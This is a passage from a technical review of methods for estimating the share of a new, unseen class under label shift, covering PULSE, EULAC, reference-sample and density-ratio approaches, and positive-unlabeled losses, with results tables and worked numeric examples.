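The seven datasets covered photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Entity30), online discussion posts (Newsgroups20), mouse cells (Tabula Muris), breast tumours (BreakHis) and skin diseases (DermNet). For each dataset, Garg and colleagues chose some classes at random to be new, gave the known classes different random shares in the source and target data, and discarded the target labels. The known classes therefore looked the same in both samples. Chaudhari and colleagues show that the conditions that are sufficient to determine the class shares under label shift are no longer sufficient when the known classes' appearance may also change.

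Each entry in the table gives the absolute error in the estimated share of the new class, followed by accuracy over all target cases, both averaged over three runs. "Pooled" is the domain discriminator.

| Data | Known classes | True new share | PULSE | One problem per class | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 0.215 | 0.008; 86.1% | 0.036; 83.6% | 0.331; 47.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85 | 0.298 | 0.078; 63.4% | 0.298; 36.3% | 0.046; 45.8% |
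| Entity30 | 24 | 0.394 | 0.054; 58.0% | 0.394; 50.7% | 0.135; 43.2% |
| Newsgroups20 | 16 | 0.373 | 0.061; 62.2% | 0.373; 52.1% | 0.176; 50.9% |
| Tabula Muris | 28 | 0.637 | 0.058; 87.8% | 0.307; 85.9% | 0.071; 73.0% |
| BreakHis | 6 | 0.271 | 0.054; 79.1% | 0.058; 75.6% | 0.090; 56.5% |
| DermNet | 18 | 0.313 | 0.043; 48.9% | 0.313; 46.0% | 0.083; 40.6% |

PULSE had the highest accuracy on all seven datasets and the smallest error in estimating the new class's share on six. The one-problem-per-class method came close to PULSE on CIFAR-10 and BreakHis, which have the fewest known classes, as expected from the argument about accumulating errors. The tables don't include standard deviations, so a difference as small as 0.054 versus 0.058 on BreakHis is weak evidence that one method is better.

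Garg and colleagues also compared PULSE with methods for open-set domain adaptation. These don't estimate the new class's share directly, so they used the fraction of target cases that each method labelled as new. The lowest error among these methods was 0.124 on CIFAR-10 and 0.133 on CIFAR-100. Garg and colleagues claim in the abstract that PULSE improves accuracy by 10–25%, but its lead over the best of these methods ranged from 5.1 percentage points on DermNet to 18.8 on Newsgroups20. The competing methods ran with default settings. On CIFAR-10, choosing the best threshold for one of them, DANCE, raised its accuracy from 70.4% to 75.6%, still well below PULSE's.

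The exception in the table is CIFAR-100, where the pooled discriminator had a lower error than PULSE (0.046 against 0.078). Its error was also lower when both methods started from a network pre-trained on unlabelled images (0.041 against 0.052). This is probably because the pooled method's two main errors, the overestimate from label shift and the underestimate from overlap, happened to cancel. Its results at other shares of the new class support this explanation. Garg and colleagues varied the share by moving more of the original classes into the new class, and the table gives the errors. "Backpropagation" is the open-set method by Saito and colleagues.

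| Data | True new share | PULSE | One problem per class | Pooled | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.406 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.232 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.583 | 0.006 | 0.036 | 0.144 | 0.265 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.448 | 0.052 | 0.448 | 0.092 | 0.075 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.568 | 0.088 | 0.568 | 0.187 | 0.030 |
| Newsgroups20 | 0.645 | 0.044 | 0.645 | 0.085 | 0.645 |
| Newsgroups20 | 0.769 | 0.179 | 0.769 | 0.064 | 0.769 |

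The pooled method's advantage on CIFAR-100 disappeared at both larger shares. But PULSE did worse than the backpropagation method on CIFAR-100 at a share of 0.568, and its error on Newsgroups20 at a share of 0.769 was nearly three times the pooled method's. PULSE can also estimate the shares well and still classify less accurately than another method. On CIFAR-10 at a share of 0.583, its accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 89.9% for the method that solves one problem per class.

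PULSE was less reliable for the known classes. On Tabula Muris, the known classes made up 36.3% of the target data, and Garg and colleagues report that the errors in their estimated shares added up to 0.388. Setting all 28 shares to zero would have given a smaller total error, 0.363. On CIFAR-10, the total was 0.091 for PULSE and 0.062 when solving one problem per class. A good estimate of the new class's share therefore does not guarantee good estimates of the others, which a hospital would need to plan for each known disease.

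The experiments provide little evidence about how PULSE handles a new class that has only just appeared. The new class's share is above 0.2 throughout the tables, and if the share were 0.05, an error of 0.05 would make the estimate either zero or 0.1. Another test used photographs of faces sorted by age, with people over 70 as the new class. The ordinary classifier, which can't report a new class, had an error of 0.11, so the new class's share was presumably 0.11. PULSE's error was 0.01, which is encouraging because people just over 70 look much like those just under. No test had a new class with a share of zero, so the results don't show how often PULSE reports a new class when there is none.

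The choice of PU method matters too. When Garg and colleagues replaced BBE with DEDPUL and changed how they trained the discriminator, PULSE's error rose from 0.008 to 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.078 to 0.231 on CIFAR-100. They made both changes at once, so these figures don't show how much of the increase came from DEDPUL. Better features helped on Entity30, where starting from a network pre-trained without labels reduced PULSE's error from 0.054 to 0.002. Entity30 is part of ImageNet, which was used for that pre-training, so the pre-training probably included images of the new classes.

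### Learning with augmented classes

Other researchers study almost the same problem under the name "learning with augmented classes", where augmented classes are those that are missing from the labelled data and appear later. *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Partial Label Learning with Augmented Classes* (2024) traces this work to LACU, a method by Da and colleagues. LACU uses unlabelled data to move the classifier's boundaries into regions where cases are sparse, without relying on an estimate of the new class's share.

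EULAC, the method introduced in *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes*, does need such an estimate. Its basic version assumes that the known classes keep their relative proportions, so it can make the pooling error. An extended version estimates each known class's share separately, applying the kernel method of Ramaswamy and colleagues to that class's labelled cases and the target data. The new class's share is then one minus the total of these estimates. This is Sanderson and Scott's reduction with a different estimator, so errors can accumulate in the same way. The paper nevertheless reports that, when the proportions had not changed, adding up the separate estimates worked at least as well as a pooled estimate.

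EULAC's main contribution is a way to measure and reduce a classifier's errors on the new class without any labelled members of it. The average loss over the target data, where loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, equals

(average loss if every target case were new) + Σ q(j) × (class j's average loss with its own label − its average loss if it were new)

The sum runs over the known classes. The first term penalises the classifier for every target case it does not label as new, which is wrong for cases from the known classes. The sum replaces the penalty on those cases with the correct one. The monitor can estimate every average from source or target data, so only the shares q(j) have to come from elsewhere.

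The same subtraction gives the detection rate for new cases. Suppose a classifier labels 5% of A cases, 10% of B cases and 20% of all target cases as new. With the true shares, known cases wrongly labelled as new make up 0.50 × 5% + 0.30 × 10% = 5.5% of the target data. The other 14.5% must be new cases, so the classifier detects 14.5/20, or 72.5%, of the new class. With PULSE's shares from the earlier example, the estimated rate is 79%. With shares of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10, it is 137%. A rate above 100% shows that the estimated new share is too low, if the measured rates are accurate and the known classes look the same as in training.

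Sanderson and Scott had used this identity to prove that a classifier could approach the lowest possible error rate, but they did not build one. EULAC turned it into a practical training objective for a particular family of loss functions. *A Generalized Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes* (Shu, He and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any loss. Because the objective subtracts one estimate from another, a large network can drive it below zero by overfitting, although a true average loss can't be negative. Shu and colleagues add a penalty whenever the estimated loss on the new class becomes negative.

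Shu and colleagues withheld half of the classes from six small datasets and report that their method was more accurate than EULAC on all six. The gain was only 0.4 percentage points on two of them, but on a dataset of image textures their method reached 93.0% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for EULAC. In their tests on larger image datasets, the known classes were equally common in the labelled and unlabelled data, so those results do not show how well the method works under label shift. Their formula for shifted classes requires the share of each known class as an input, which a monitor would have to get from PULSE or another estimator.

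## Likelihood methods that reuse a trained classifier or allow overlapping classes

PULSE (Garg and colleagues) solves several positive-unlabeled (PU) problems and rescales the results. Maximum likelihood could instead fit all the shares together, but the closed-set version has no term for a new class. Adding one requires knowing how likely each input is in that class, and the source data contain no examples of it. To supply this missing information, *Open Set Label Shift with Test Time Out-of-Distribution Reference* (Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2025) uses a sample of outside examples to stand in for the new class, while Liu and colleagues (2025) assume a formula for how the new class differs from the known ones.

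### A second classifier and a reference sample

Ye and colleagues keep the trained classifier f unchanged and add a second classifier h, which gives the probability that a case belongs to one of the known classes. The monitor needs a reference sample of cases from outside those classes to find out how h behaves on them. A hospital might use records of patients with diseases the classifier does not cover. Ye's doctoral thesis, *Label Shift Problem for Image Classification Tasks*, notes that the method needs this sample only at test time, so a hospital could apply the method to a classifier already in use.

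The method assumes that the reference cases have the same distribution as the new class. If they do, the monitor has a sample from every class in the target data, and the problem becomes ordinary label shift with k + 1 classes. The new class can then overlap with the known ones, as long as no class's distribution is a weighted sum of the others.

**Stage 1** finds the mix of known and new cases for which h is calibrated. A probability of 0.6 means something different if h was built for data with 50% known cases than if it was built for data with 90%. Let μ₁ be the average of h over source cases, μ₀ its average over reference cases, and ρ the known share in the mix. If h is calibrated, its average over the whole mix must equal ρ, so ρ = ρμ₁ + (1 − ρ)μ₀, which gives

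ρ = μ₀ / (1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

With averages of 0.90 on source cases and 0.20 on reference cases, ρ is 0.20/0.30, or two thirds. If A and B are equally common in the source data, h and f together behave like a classifier built for data in which A, B and the new class each make up a third.

**Stage 2** runs the closed-set EM algorithm with one extra class. The probability of known class j is h(x) times f's probability for j, and the probability of the new class is 1 − h(x). Suppose h(x) is 0.6 for a case and f gives known classes A and B a probability of 0.5 each. The three probabilities are then 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.4 for the new class. If the current estimates of the target shares are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the algorithm divides each share by one third and multiplies the probabilities by the resulting ratios, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6. Rescaling the products to sum to 1 gives 0.47 for A, 0.28 for B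 and 0.25 for the new class.

Ye and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the maximum-likelihood shares. The negative log-likelihood is convex in the shares, so it has no local minimum worse than the global one. Another closed-set estimator, such as the one Zhang and colleagues published in 2026, could in principle replace EM here, because the reference sample completes the set of classes.

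**Stage 3** corrects the new share when h is not a true probability, as is usual for out-of-distribution detectors. If h outputs only 0 or 1, stage 2 returns the fraction of flagged target cases as the new share, which is wrong whenever the detector makes errors that do not cancel. The correction uses the fact that h's average over the target data is a mixture of its averages over known and new cases:

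known share = (average over target − μ₀) / (μ₁ − μ₀)

This is the BBSE formula for two classes, known and new. The detector in the first section flagged 5% of known cases, 60% of new cases and 16% of the target data, so its averages are 0.95, 0.40 and 0.84. The known share is then (0.84 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40) = 0.80, which is correct. The 60% detection rate comes from the reference sample.

The correction is valid only if h has the same average in every known class or those classes have kept their relative proportions. Suppose the detector flags no A cases and 10% of B cases, so that its average flag rate in the source data is still 5%. It would flag 15% of the target data, and the estimated new share would be 0.10/0.55, or 0.18. A monitor can measure the false-alarm rate for each class on held-out source data.

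Stage 3 also does not correct the ratio of A to B. With a detector that outputs 0 or 1, the estimates for A and B come only from unflagged cases, which in this example include 40% of the new-class cases. If the classifier labels these missed cases the same way it labels other new-class cases, and stage 2 uses only its predicted labels, the estimated split is 55% A and 45% B, while the true split is 62.5% to 37.5%. BBSE's estimate was 47% to 53%, so the detector removes about half of the error.

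### How precise the new share can be

Ye and colleagues bound the sampling errors in stages 1 and 3. In stage 1, the error in ρ is at most

1/(1 − μ₁ + μ₀) × √(log(1/δ)/(2n))

where n is the size of the smaller of the source and reference samples. In stage 3, the error in the known share, and therefore in the new share, is at most

1/|μ₁ − μ₀| × √(2 log(1/δ)/n)

where n is the smallest of the source, reference and target samples. They state both bounds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. But each average can err in either direction, and adding up those possibilities gives 1 − 4δ for stage 1 and 1 − 6δ for stage 3.

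The stage 3 margin is 0.056 with the detector above, 10,000 cases in each sample and 95% confidence under the stricter count. If the hospital could find only 1,000 reference cases, the margin would be 0.18, almost as large as the new share. A detector that separates known from reference cases poorly has a small |μ₁ − μ₀|, which widens the margin further. Neither bound accounts for differences between the reference sample and the new class.

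### When the reference cases do not resemble the new class

Suppose the detector flags 90% of the reference cases but only 60% of the real new cases, because the new disease is harder to spot. The estimated new share is then (0.16 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.13 instead of the true 0.20. If the detector flags only 30% of the reference cases, the estimate is 0.44, and if it flags fewer than 16%, the estimate is greater than one. If it flags all of them, the estimate is 0.116, the lower limit that the monitor could have calculated without a reference sample.

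For a given new class and detector, a mismatch makes the estimated new share a constant multiple of the true share. In the 90% case the constant is 0.55/0.85, or about 0.65. If the true share doubled from 0.10 to 0.20, the estimate would double from 0.065 to 0.13. If there were no new class, the estimate would be zero. The estimates can therefore show the correct relative change in the share even when they are wrong about its size, provided that the false-alarm rate and the appearance of the new class stay the same.

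In their experiments, Ye and colleagues made reference cases from the source images themselves, by blending each image with random noise:

reference image = (1 − γ) × source image + γ × noise

γ was set to 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the dataset. The resulting images avoid the need to collect outside data, but they are grainy pictures of known classes. Using them assumes that the detector responds to grain much as it would to a new kind of object. They also helped convert the detectors' raw scores into values between 0 and 1, so a poor reference sample can affect every stage.

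### Experiments with image classifiers

The experiments used three collections of photographs, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, which have 10, 100 and 200 known classes. The new images came from other datasets, including handwritten digits, house numbers and textures, which Ye and colleagues grouped as "near" to or "far" from the known classes. They tested five existing detectors as h, including OpenMax, which models the features of each class; MLS, which uses the classifier's largest raw output; and KNN, which uses the distance to the nearest training cases.

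In the setting shown, half of the target cases are new, and the most common known class is ten times as common as the rarest. Ye and colleagues compared the true and estimated ratios of target share to source share for each known class, and the table gives the average squared error. These ratios cover only the proportions among known cases, so the table does not show the error in the estimated share of new cases. The "no shift" column gives the error from assuming that the proportions among known cases have not changed.

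| Known classes and new images | No shift | BBSE | Closed-set likelihood | OpenMax | MLS | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.487 | 0.172 | 0.168 | 0.068 | 0.026 | 0.035 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.487 | 0.400 | 0.458 | 0.186 | 0.042 | 0.075 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.426 | 0.529 | 0.870 | 0.387 | 0.323 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.426 | 4.118 | 9.656 | 2.223 | 1.289 | 1.188 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 0.436 | 0.564 | 1.152 | 0.699 | 0.194 | 0.309 |
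| ImageNet-200, far | 0.436 | 1.148 | 4.095 | 2.500 | 0.118 | 0.158 |

With the MLS detector, the method beat both closed-set estimators in every row. But on CIFAR-100 with far images, all five detectors gave a larger error than assuming no shift. The error also depends heavily on the choice of detector. On ImageNet-200 with far images, it was 0.118 with MLS and 2.500 with OpenMax, which was worse than BBSE.

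The advantage shrinks when the new class is rare. On CIFAR-10 with near images and one new case for every hundred known ones, closed-set maximum likelihood had an error of 0.002. The new method matched this with OpenMax, but its error was 0.007 with MLS and 0.211 with a fifth detector, ASH. When new cases are this rare, false alarms can distort the estimated shares of the known classes more than the new class does.

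Ye and colleagues plot their estimates of the new class's share against the true values. The uncorrected estimates rise roughly linearly with the true share but differ from it, as the stage 3 formula predicts. The correction moves them closer to the true values.

Ye and colleagues also varied γ from 0.1 to 0.5 on CIFAR-100 with OpenMax and describe the results as stable. In the setting of the table, the error with near images rose only from 0.396 to 0.486, but with far images it rose from 2.15 to 3.10 when γ increased just from 0.1 to 0.2. They used 0.1 for this dataset, but a monitor without labelled target data could not have identified it as the better choice. The test also changed only the amount of noise and did not compare noisy images with a reference sample of real objects.

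Correcting the classifier with the estimated shares improved its accuracy over the baseline only slightly, by at most 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on CIFAR-100.

Other detectors could replace h. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes one for models that adapt during deployment, which measures how far a target case lies from typical examples of the known classes. Such a detector can rank cases without outside examples, but stage 3 would still need a reference sample to estimate how often it flags cases from the new class.

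### The density-ratio model

Liu and colleagues do without a reference sample by assuming that all the classes, including the new one, are related by a common formula. They take one known class as the baseline, here A, and write every other class's density as

p(x|j) = p(x|A) × exp(α_j + β_j · φ(x))

This is the density-ratio model. The user chooses the features φ(x) beforehand, and the method estimates a number α_j and weights β_j for each class. The features may be the inputs, their squares and products, or the internal features of a trained network. The model is called semiparametric because it assumes a formula for the ratios between class densities but none for the baseline density.

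To see why this determines the shares, suppose a blood measurement follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every class, and a mean of 0 in A, 2 in B and 1 in the new class. Relative to A, the density of B is e^(2x−2) and that of the new class is e^(x−0.5). Dividing the target density by A's density gives

q(x)/p(x|A) = 0.50 + 0.30 e^(2x−2) + 0.20 e^(x−0.5)

Every reading can occur in every class, so separability and both positivity conditions fail. The model still determines the shares uniquely. With t = eˣ, the right-hand side is the polynomial 0.50 + 0.121t + 0.041t², and two polynomials that agree everywhere have the same coefficients. More generally, a sum of exponentials with different weights β can't equal another such sum with different terms. The earlier trick of redefining half of A and half of B as new no longer works, because the redefined class's ratio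 would be a sum of three terms and the model allows only one.

The density-ratio model can estimate the new class's share correctly even where irreducibility fails. In an earlier example, both classes were normally distributed with mean 0, and the standard deviation was 1 for the known class and 2 for the new one. The smallest new share that fits the data is half the true share, or 0.10 if the true share is 0.20. But the ratio of the new density to the known one is 0.5 e^(0.375x²), which has the required form if φ(x) includes x², so the model would return 0.20 given enough data.

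This extra information comes entirely from the assumed formula. The same target data also fit a known share of 0.90 and a new share of 0.10, with a new class whose density has two humps and falls to zero at x = 0. The model excludes this class because its ratio is not a single exponential of x and x². If the two-humped class is the real one, the model's estimate of the new share is twice the true value, and collecting more data will not reveal the error.

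Liu and colleagues prove that the shares are unique if the weights β differ between classes, no feature is redundant and the new class's share is above zero. The last condition matters for monitoring because, if there is no new class, its α and β can take any value without affecting the target distribution, so they cannot be estimated.

### The E and M steps

Liu and colleagues also fit their model with an EM algorithm, but theirs must estimate the new class's density as well as the shares. Here q(j) is the current estimate of class j's target share, and α and β are zero for A.

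**E step.** For each target case, calculate the probability that it belongs to class j:

w(j|x) = q(j) exp(α_j + β_j · φ(x)) / Σ q(l) exp(α_l + β_l · φ(x))

The sum runs over all k + 1 classes. In the blood example, a reading of 1 has the same density in A and B and 1.65 times that density in the new class. Multiplying these relative densities by the true shares gives 0.50 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.33 for the new class, so the probabilities are 0.44, 0.27 and 0.29.

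**M step.** Update the estimates as follows:

1. Set each q(j) to the average of w(j|x) over the target cases.
2. Fit a multinomial logistic regression with k + 1 labels to the source and target cases together. Each source case counts fully towards its own label, and each target case counts towards every label in proportion to w(j|x). The slopes are the new β_j.
3. Adjust the intercepts for the sizes of the classes in the pooled data. If N(j) is the number of source cases in class j plus the total of w(j|x) over the target cases, α_j is the fitted intercept minus log(N(j)/N(A)).

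The regression is standard, and common statistical software can run it. Target cases that fit the known classes poorly get a higher probability of belonging to the new class, and these probabilities affect the new class's slopes in the next round.

The M step also assigns the baseline class a probability at each observed input, which replaces a formula for its density. This probability is the regression's fitted probability of A at that input divided by N(A). (The paper's formula divides by the total number of cases instead, which would leave the probabilities adding up to less than one.)

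No round lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm may stop at a local maximum. Liu and colleagues recommend trying several starting values and stopping when the gain in log-likelihood falls below about 0.00001. The method of Ye and colleagues avoids the problem of local maxima because it treats the classifiers' outputs as fixed and estimates only the shares.

### Confidence intervals for the shares

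Because the baseline distribution is a set of probabilities on the observed cases, the resulting likelihood is called an empirical likelihood. To find out whether a share of s is plausible for some class, the monitor fixes that share at s, fits everything else again and compares the two log-likelihoods:

R(s) = 2 × (log-likelihood of the best fit − log-likelihood of the best fit with the share fixed at s)

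If s is the true share, R(s) follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples. The 95th percentile of that distribution is 3.84, so the 95% confidence interval contains every s with R(s) at most 3.84. The same procedure works for the new class and for each known class.

Liu and colleagues believe these are the first statistically valid confidence intervals for class shares in this setting. PULSE gives only point estimates.

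The theory behind the intervals requires that the new class's share be above zero and that the samples be large relative to that share. An interval from 0.01 to 0.05 therefore does not prove that a new class exists. To test for one, a monitor should start with the lower limit from Blanchard and colleagues, which is valid when the new class's share is zero.

### Simulations and phone prices

Liu and colleagues simulated three known classes and one new class, with six features that were independent and normally distributed within each class. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew 1,200 source and 1,200 target cases. The target shares were 0.40 for the new class and 0.20 for each known class. The new class's mean was about 1.7 standard deviations from the means of two known classes. If the new class and one of these two were equally common, even an ideal classifier separating only that pair would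 be wrong about 19% of the time.

With equal numbers of source cases in each known class, the average estimate of the new class's share was within 1% of the truth, and the root mean square error was 0.040. PULSE's estimates averaged 6% (0.024) too high, with a root mean square error of 0.101, so most of its error came from variation between runs rather than bias. Results were similar when half of the source cases came from one class. Across both settings and the three classes reported, the 95% intervals contained the true share between 93.3% and 95.1% of the time.

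An error of 0.040 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.32 to 0.48, so overlap makes the estimate imprecise even when the model is exactly right, as it was here. Normal distributions with equal spreads satisfy the density-ratio formula with φ(x) = x, so the simulations confirm the theory but do not test what happens when the formula is wrong. Liu and colleagues leave that for future work.

They also applied the method to a public dataset of 2,000 mobile phones in four price ranges, with 20 features such as memory and weight. They treated the most expensive range as the new class. The source data had 250 phones from each of the other three ranges, and the target data had another 250 from each of those ranges and all 500 phones from the most expensive one.

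| Price range | True share | Liu and colleagues | 95% interval | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.20 | 0.207 | 0.185–0.230 | 0.112 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.188 | 0.166–0.210 | 0.133 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.191 | 0.170–0.214 | 0.368 |
| Highest (new) | 0.40 | 0.414 | 0.387–0.442 | 0.388 |

Each of the four intervals contains the true share. PULSE's estimate of the new class's share was slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.012 compared with 0.014. Its large errors were in the known classes, especially the third price range, whose share it estimated at nearly twice the true value. The most expensive phones are likely to be most similar to those in the next range down, so this is probably the problem described in the previous section, where a new class that resembles one known class distorts the relative shares.

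The phone data are a weak test of how the method handles overlapping classes. The interval for the new class's share is 0.055 wide, and the usual interval computed from the true labels of 1,250 randomly chosen phones would be 0.054 wide. Missing labels could add so little width only if the features separate the classes almost completely, and the method did classify 94.5% of held-out phones correctly, compared with 78.9% for PULSE. The evidence that the method works under heavy overlap comes from the simulations.

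### Checking the assumptions

A monitor can use source data to test each method's assumptions about the known classes. For the method of Ye and colleagues, the monitor checks that f is calibrated and that h has a similar average in every known class. For the density-ratio model, the monitor fits a logistic regression to the known classes with the chosen features and checks its calibration on held-out cases. If the known classes do not follow the formula, there is little reason to expect the new one to. Liu and colleagues suggest replacing the formula with a neural network for the ratios among known classes, but the new class's ratio would still need an assumed form.

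The target data can sometimes show that a reference sample does not match the new class. If it does match, the distribution of the detector's scores in the target data must be a mixture of the distributions for known and reference cases. Suppose 10% of target cases fall in some range of scores, compared with 2% of known cases and 3% of reference cases. No mixture of 2% and 3% gives 10%, so the reference sample does not represent the new class. But if half of the new class resembles the reference cases and the other half resembles known cases, a mixture can fit the scores perfectly even though the estimated share of the new class is half the true share.

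Repeating the estimate with several plausible reference samples would show how much it depends on the choice of sample. A hospital might use records from different groups of diseases outside the classifier's list. If the estimates ranged from 0.13 to 0.44, as in the example above, the hospital would have learned little about the new disease's share beyond its lower limit. Close agreement would be more reassuring, but the new disease might still be unlike any of the samples.

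For the density-ratio model, the equivalent check is to change the features. If adding squared features moves the new class's estimated share from 0.10 to 0.20, the estimate depends on the choice of formula. The drawback of adding features is that each one requires another weight for every class except the baseline. With 500 features from a neural network, the new class alone would have 501 unknown values. Liu and colleagues used at most 20 features and leave methods for high-dimensional data to future work, so their results don't show how the model would perform on X-rays.

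Merging several unseen classes into one can also make the formula fail, even if it holds for each class. Suppose one new disease lowers a blood measurement and another raises it. With φ(x) = x, the ratio between the new and known densities either always rises or always falls as x increases, so the model can describe either disease alone but not both together. Adding x² to φ lets the ratio be high at both ends. Someone monitoring the data who did not suspect two diseases would have little reason to add it, though a poor fit to the target data might suggest the problem.

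## Deciding which individual cases belong to the new class

A hospital that knows a new disease accounts for 20% of its patients still has to decide which patients to test for it. With one known class and exact distributions, the share would settle this:

probability of being known = known share × p(x)/q(x)

The remaining probability is the chance that the case belongs to the new class. Nobody can estimate p and q directly for scans or long patient records, so the monitor has to train a classifier without any labelled examples of the new class.

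### Why a domain discriminator flags known cases

A monitor that uses a domain discriminator to detect new cases can flag cases that are probably known. New cases occur only in the target data, so the monitor could flag every case whose score s(x), the probability of coming from the source, is below 0.5. With equal samples, an ideal discriminator scores a case below 0.5 whenever p(x) is less than q(x), which happens whenever the case's probability of being known is below the known share. If the known share is 0.80, the monitor would flag a case with a 79% chance of being known.

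Rescaling the discriminator's score s corrects this. The ratio s/(1 − s) equals p/q, so multiplying it by the known share gives the probability that a case belongs to a known class. In the three-pattern example, pattern 2 had a score of 0.469, so the probability is 0.80 × 0.469/0.531, or about 0.71. The discriminator alone would flag these cases as new, although most of them are known.

Rescaling can't correct a discriminator that has memorised its training data. Suppose the monitor trains it on 1,000 source and 1,000 target cases, and 800 of the target cases are known. These 800 have the same distribution as the source cases but are labelled "target", so no general rule can separate them from the source cases. A large network can still lower its training loss by memorising individual records, until it gives all 800 a score near zero. It then misclassifies these known cases as new, and makes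 the same error on fresh cases that resemble them.

In 2021, Garg and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 photographs. Early in training, target images from the known classes scored much higher than those from the new class, but the two groups became harder to separate as training continued. Stopping early would help, but it requires knowing when to stop. In their tests, stopping when the loss on held-out source and target cases no longer fell left the network undertrained.

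### The unbiased loss and its non-negative correction

Some early PU methods treated target cases as new but gave them less weight, and finding good weights took a lot of computation. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, describe how the unbiased PU loss (uPU), which du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama developed in 2014 and 2015, removed the need for this tuning. It requires only the known share:

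known share × L(source, known) + L(target, new) − known share × L(source, new)

L(source, known) is the average loss over source cases when the correct label is "known", and the other terms are defined the same way. This is the EULAC loss with a single known class. The last term again removes the penalty that the middle term wrongly puts on known cases.

The detector from the first section flags 5% of known cases and 16% of target cases. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the three terms are 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04, 0.84 and 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, so the estimated error rate is 0.04 + 0.84 − 0.76 = 0.12. This equals the true error rate. False alarms make up 4% of the target data, and the detector misses 40% of the new cases, which are 20% of the target data, adding another 8%.

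This estimate is correct on average for a classifier chosen in advance, but not for a flexible network trained on the same data. A network that has memorised both samples labels every source case "known" and every target case "new". The first two terms are then zero and the third, which is subtracted, is 0.80, so the estimated error rate is −0.80. If the loss has no upper limit, training can push the estimate down indefinitely. Kiryo and colleagues trained a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. The training loss fell below zero. On test data, the network at first did better than one trained on a few labelled examples of both classes, but it ended up worse.

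Their correction, nnPU, relies on the fact that the last two terms together estimate the new share times the average loss on new cases, which can't be negative. It replaces a negative value with zero:

known share × L(source, known) + max{0, L(target, new) − known share × L(source, new)}

The network is trained on small batches of data. When the difference in the braces is negative for a batch, the training algorithm takes a step that raises it, which undoes some of the memorising. The corrected loss is slightly too high on average, but Kiryo and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as the sample sizes grow. In their experiments on four datasets of images, text and numerical features, uPU overfitted but nnPU did not.

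They also gave nnPU the wrong known share, from 20% too low to 20% too high. On the digits, understating the known share did more harm than overstating it, and on CIFAR-10 the highest value they tried gave the best results. They suggest that a higher known share moves nnPU further from the loss that overfits. Overstating the known share means understating the new share, which may still be unsafe for a monitor. The true known shares in these tests were between 0.40 and 0.50, so a 20% error moved the new share by at most 0.10. With a known share of 0.80, overstating it by 20% would shrink the new share from 0.20 to 0.04.

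The monitor can't choose the share by minimizing the loss. Chen and colleagues point out that the loss is lowest when the share of known cases is set to 1 and every case is labelled "known". The three terms are then 0, 1 and 1, and the two 1s cancel, so the estimated error is zero whatever the data.

Chen and colleagues propose a loss that doesn't contain the share at all. If Φ(x) is the classifier's probability that a case is known, the loss is

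log(average of Φ over target cases) − average of log Φ over source cases

Multiplying Φ by a constant leaves this loss unchanged, so minimising it gives the right probabilities only up to a common factor. Chen and colleagues fix the factor by setting the largest probability to 1. In the three-pattern example, the minimising Φ is proportional to p/q, which is 1.25, 0.882 and 0. Dividing by 1.25 gives 1, 0.706 and 0, and the average of these over the target data is 0.80, the true known share. The method therefore also estimates the share, which saves a step, but setting the maximum to 1 amounts to the same assumption that an anchor set exists.

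### Dropping the cases most likely to be known

In 2021, Garg and colleagues found that nnPU was still well short of a network trained on source cases and correctly labelled new ones. If the monitor could remove the known cases from the target sample, the rest would serve as labelled examples of the new class. Their Conditional Value Ignoring Risk (CVIR) loss, the basis of the retraining step in (TED)ⁿ, approximates this by using the network's own early scores. Each round of training has two steps:

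1. Rank the target cases by their current probability of being known, and set aside the top fraction, equal to the known share.
2. Train on the source cases as "known" and the remaining target cases as "new", minimising known share × L(source, known) + new share × L(remaining target, new).

With 1,000 target cases and a known-class share of 0.80, each round sets aside 800 cases and trains on the other 200. All 1,000 are ranked again in the next round, so a case set aside by mistake can return. Known cases that are set aside no longer carry the label "new", so memorising them does not reduce the training loss.

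The effect of an error in the share depends on its direction. If the monitor uses 0.70, the network trains on 300 target cases, and at least 100 of them are known cases labelled "new". If the monitor uses 0.90, the network trains on only 100, and at least half of the new cases are left out. The omitted cases are probably those that most resemble known ones, so the network never learns to recognise them.

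The table gives the accuracy from the 2021 experiments, in which half of the target cases were known and every method received the correct share.

| Data and network | CVIR | nnPU | uPU | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR halves, ResNet | 82.3% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 76.9% |
| CIFAR halves, all-convolutional | 78.1% | 73.4% | 72.5% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR halves, simple network | 66.9% | 63.1% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
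| Dogs and cats, ResNet | 73.3% | 71.8% | 68.8% | 67.3% |
| Dogs and cats, all-convolutional | 71.7% | 67.9% | 67.5% | 70.5% |
| MNIST halves, simple network | 96.3% | 96.1% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Digits 1 and 7, simple network | 98.7% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 96.9% |
| IMDb reviews, BERT | 87.4% | 86.2% | 85.9% | 86.1% |

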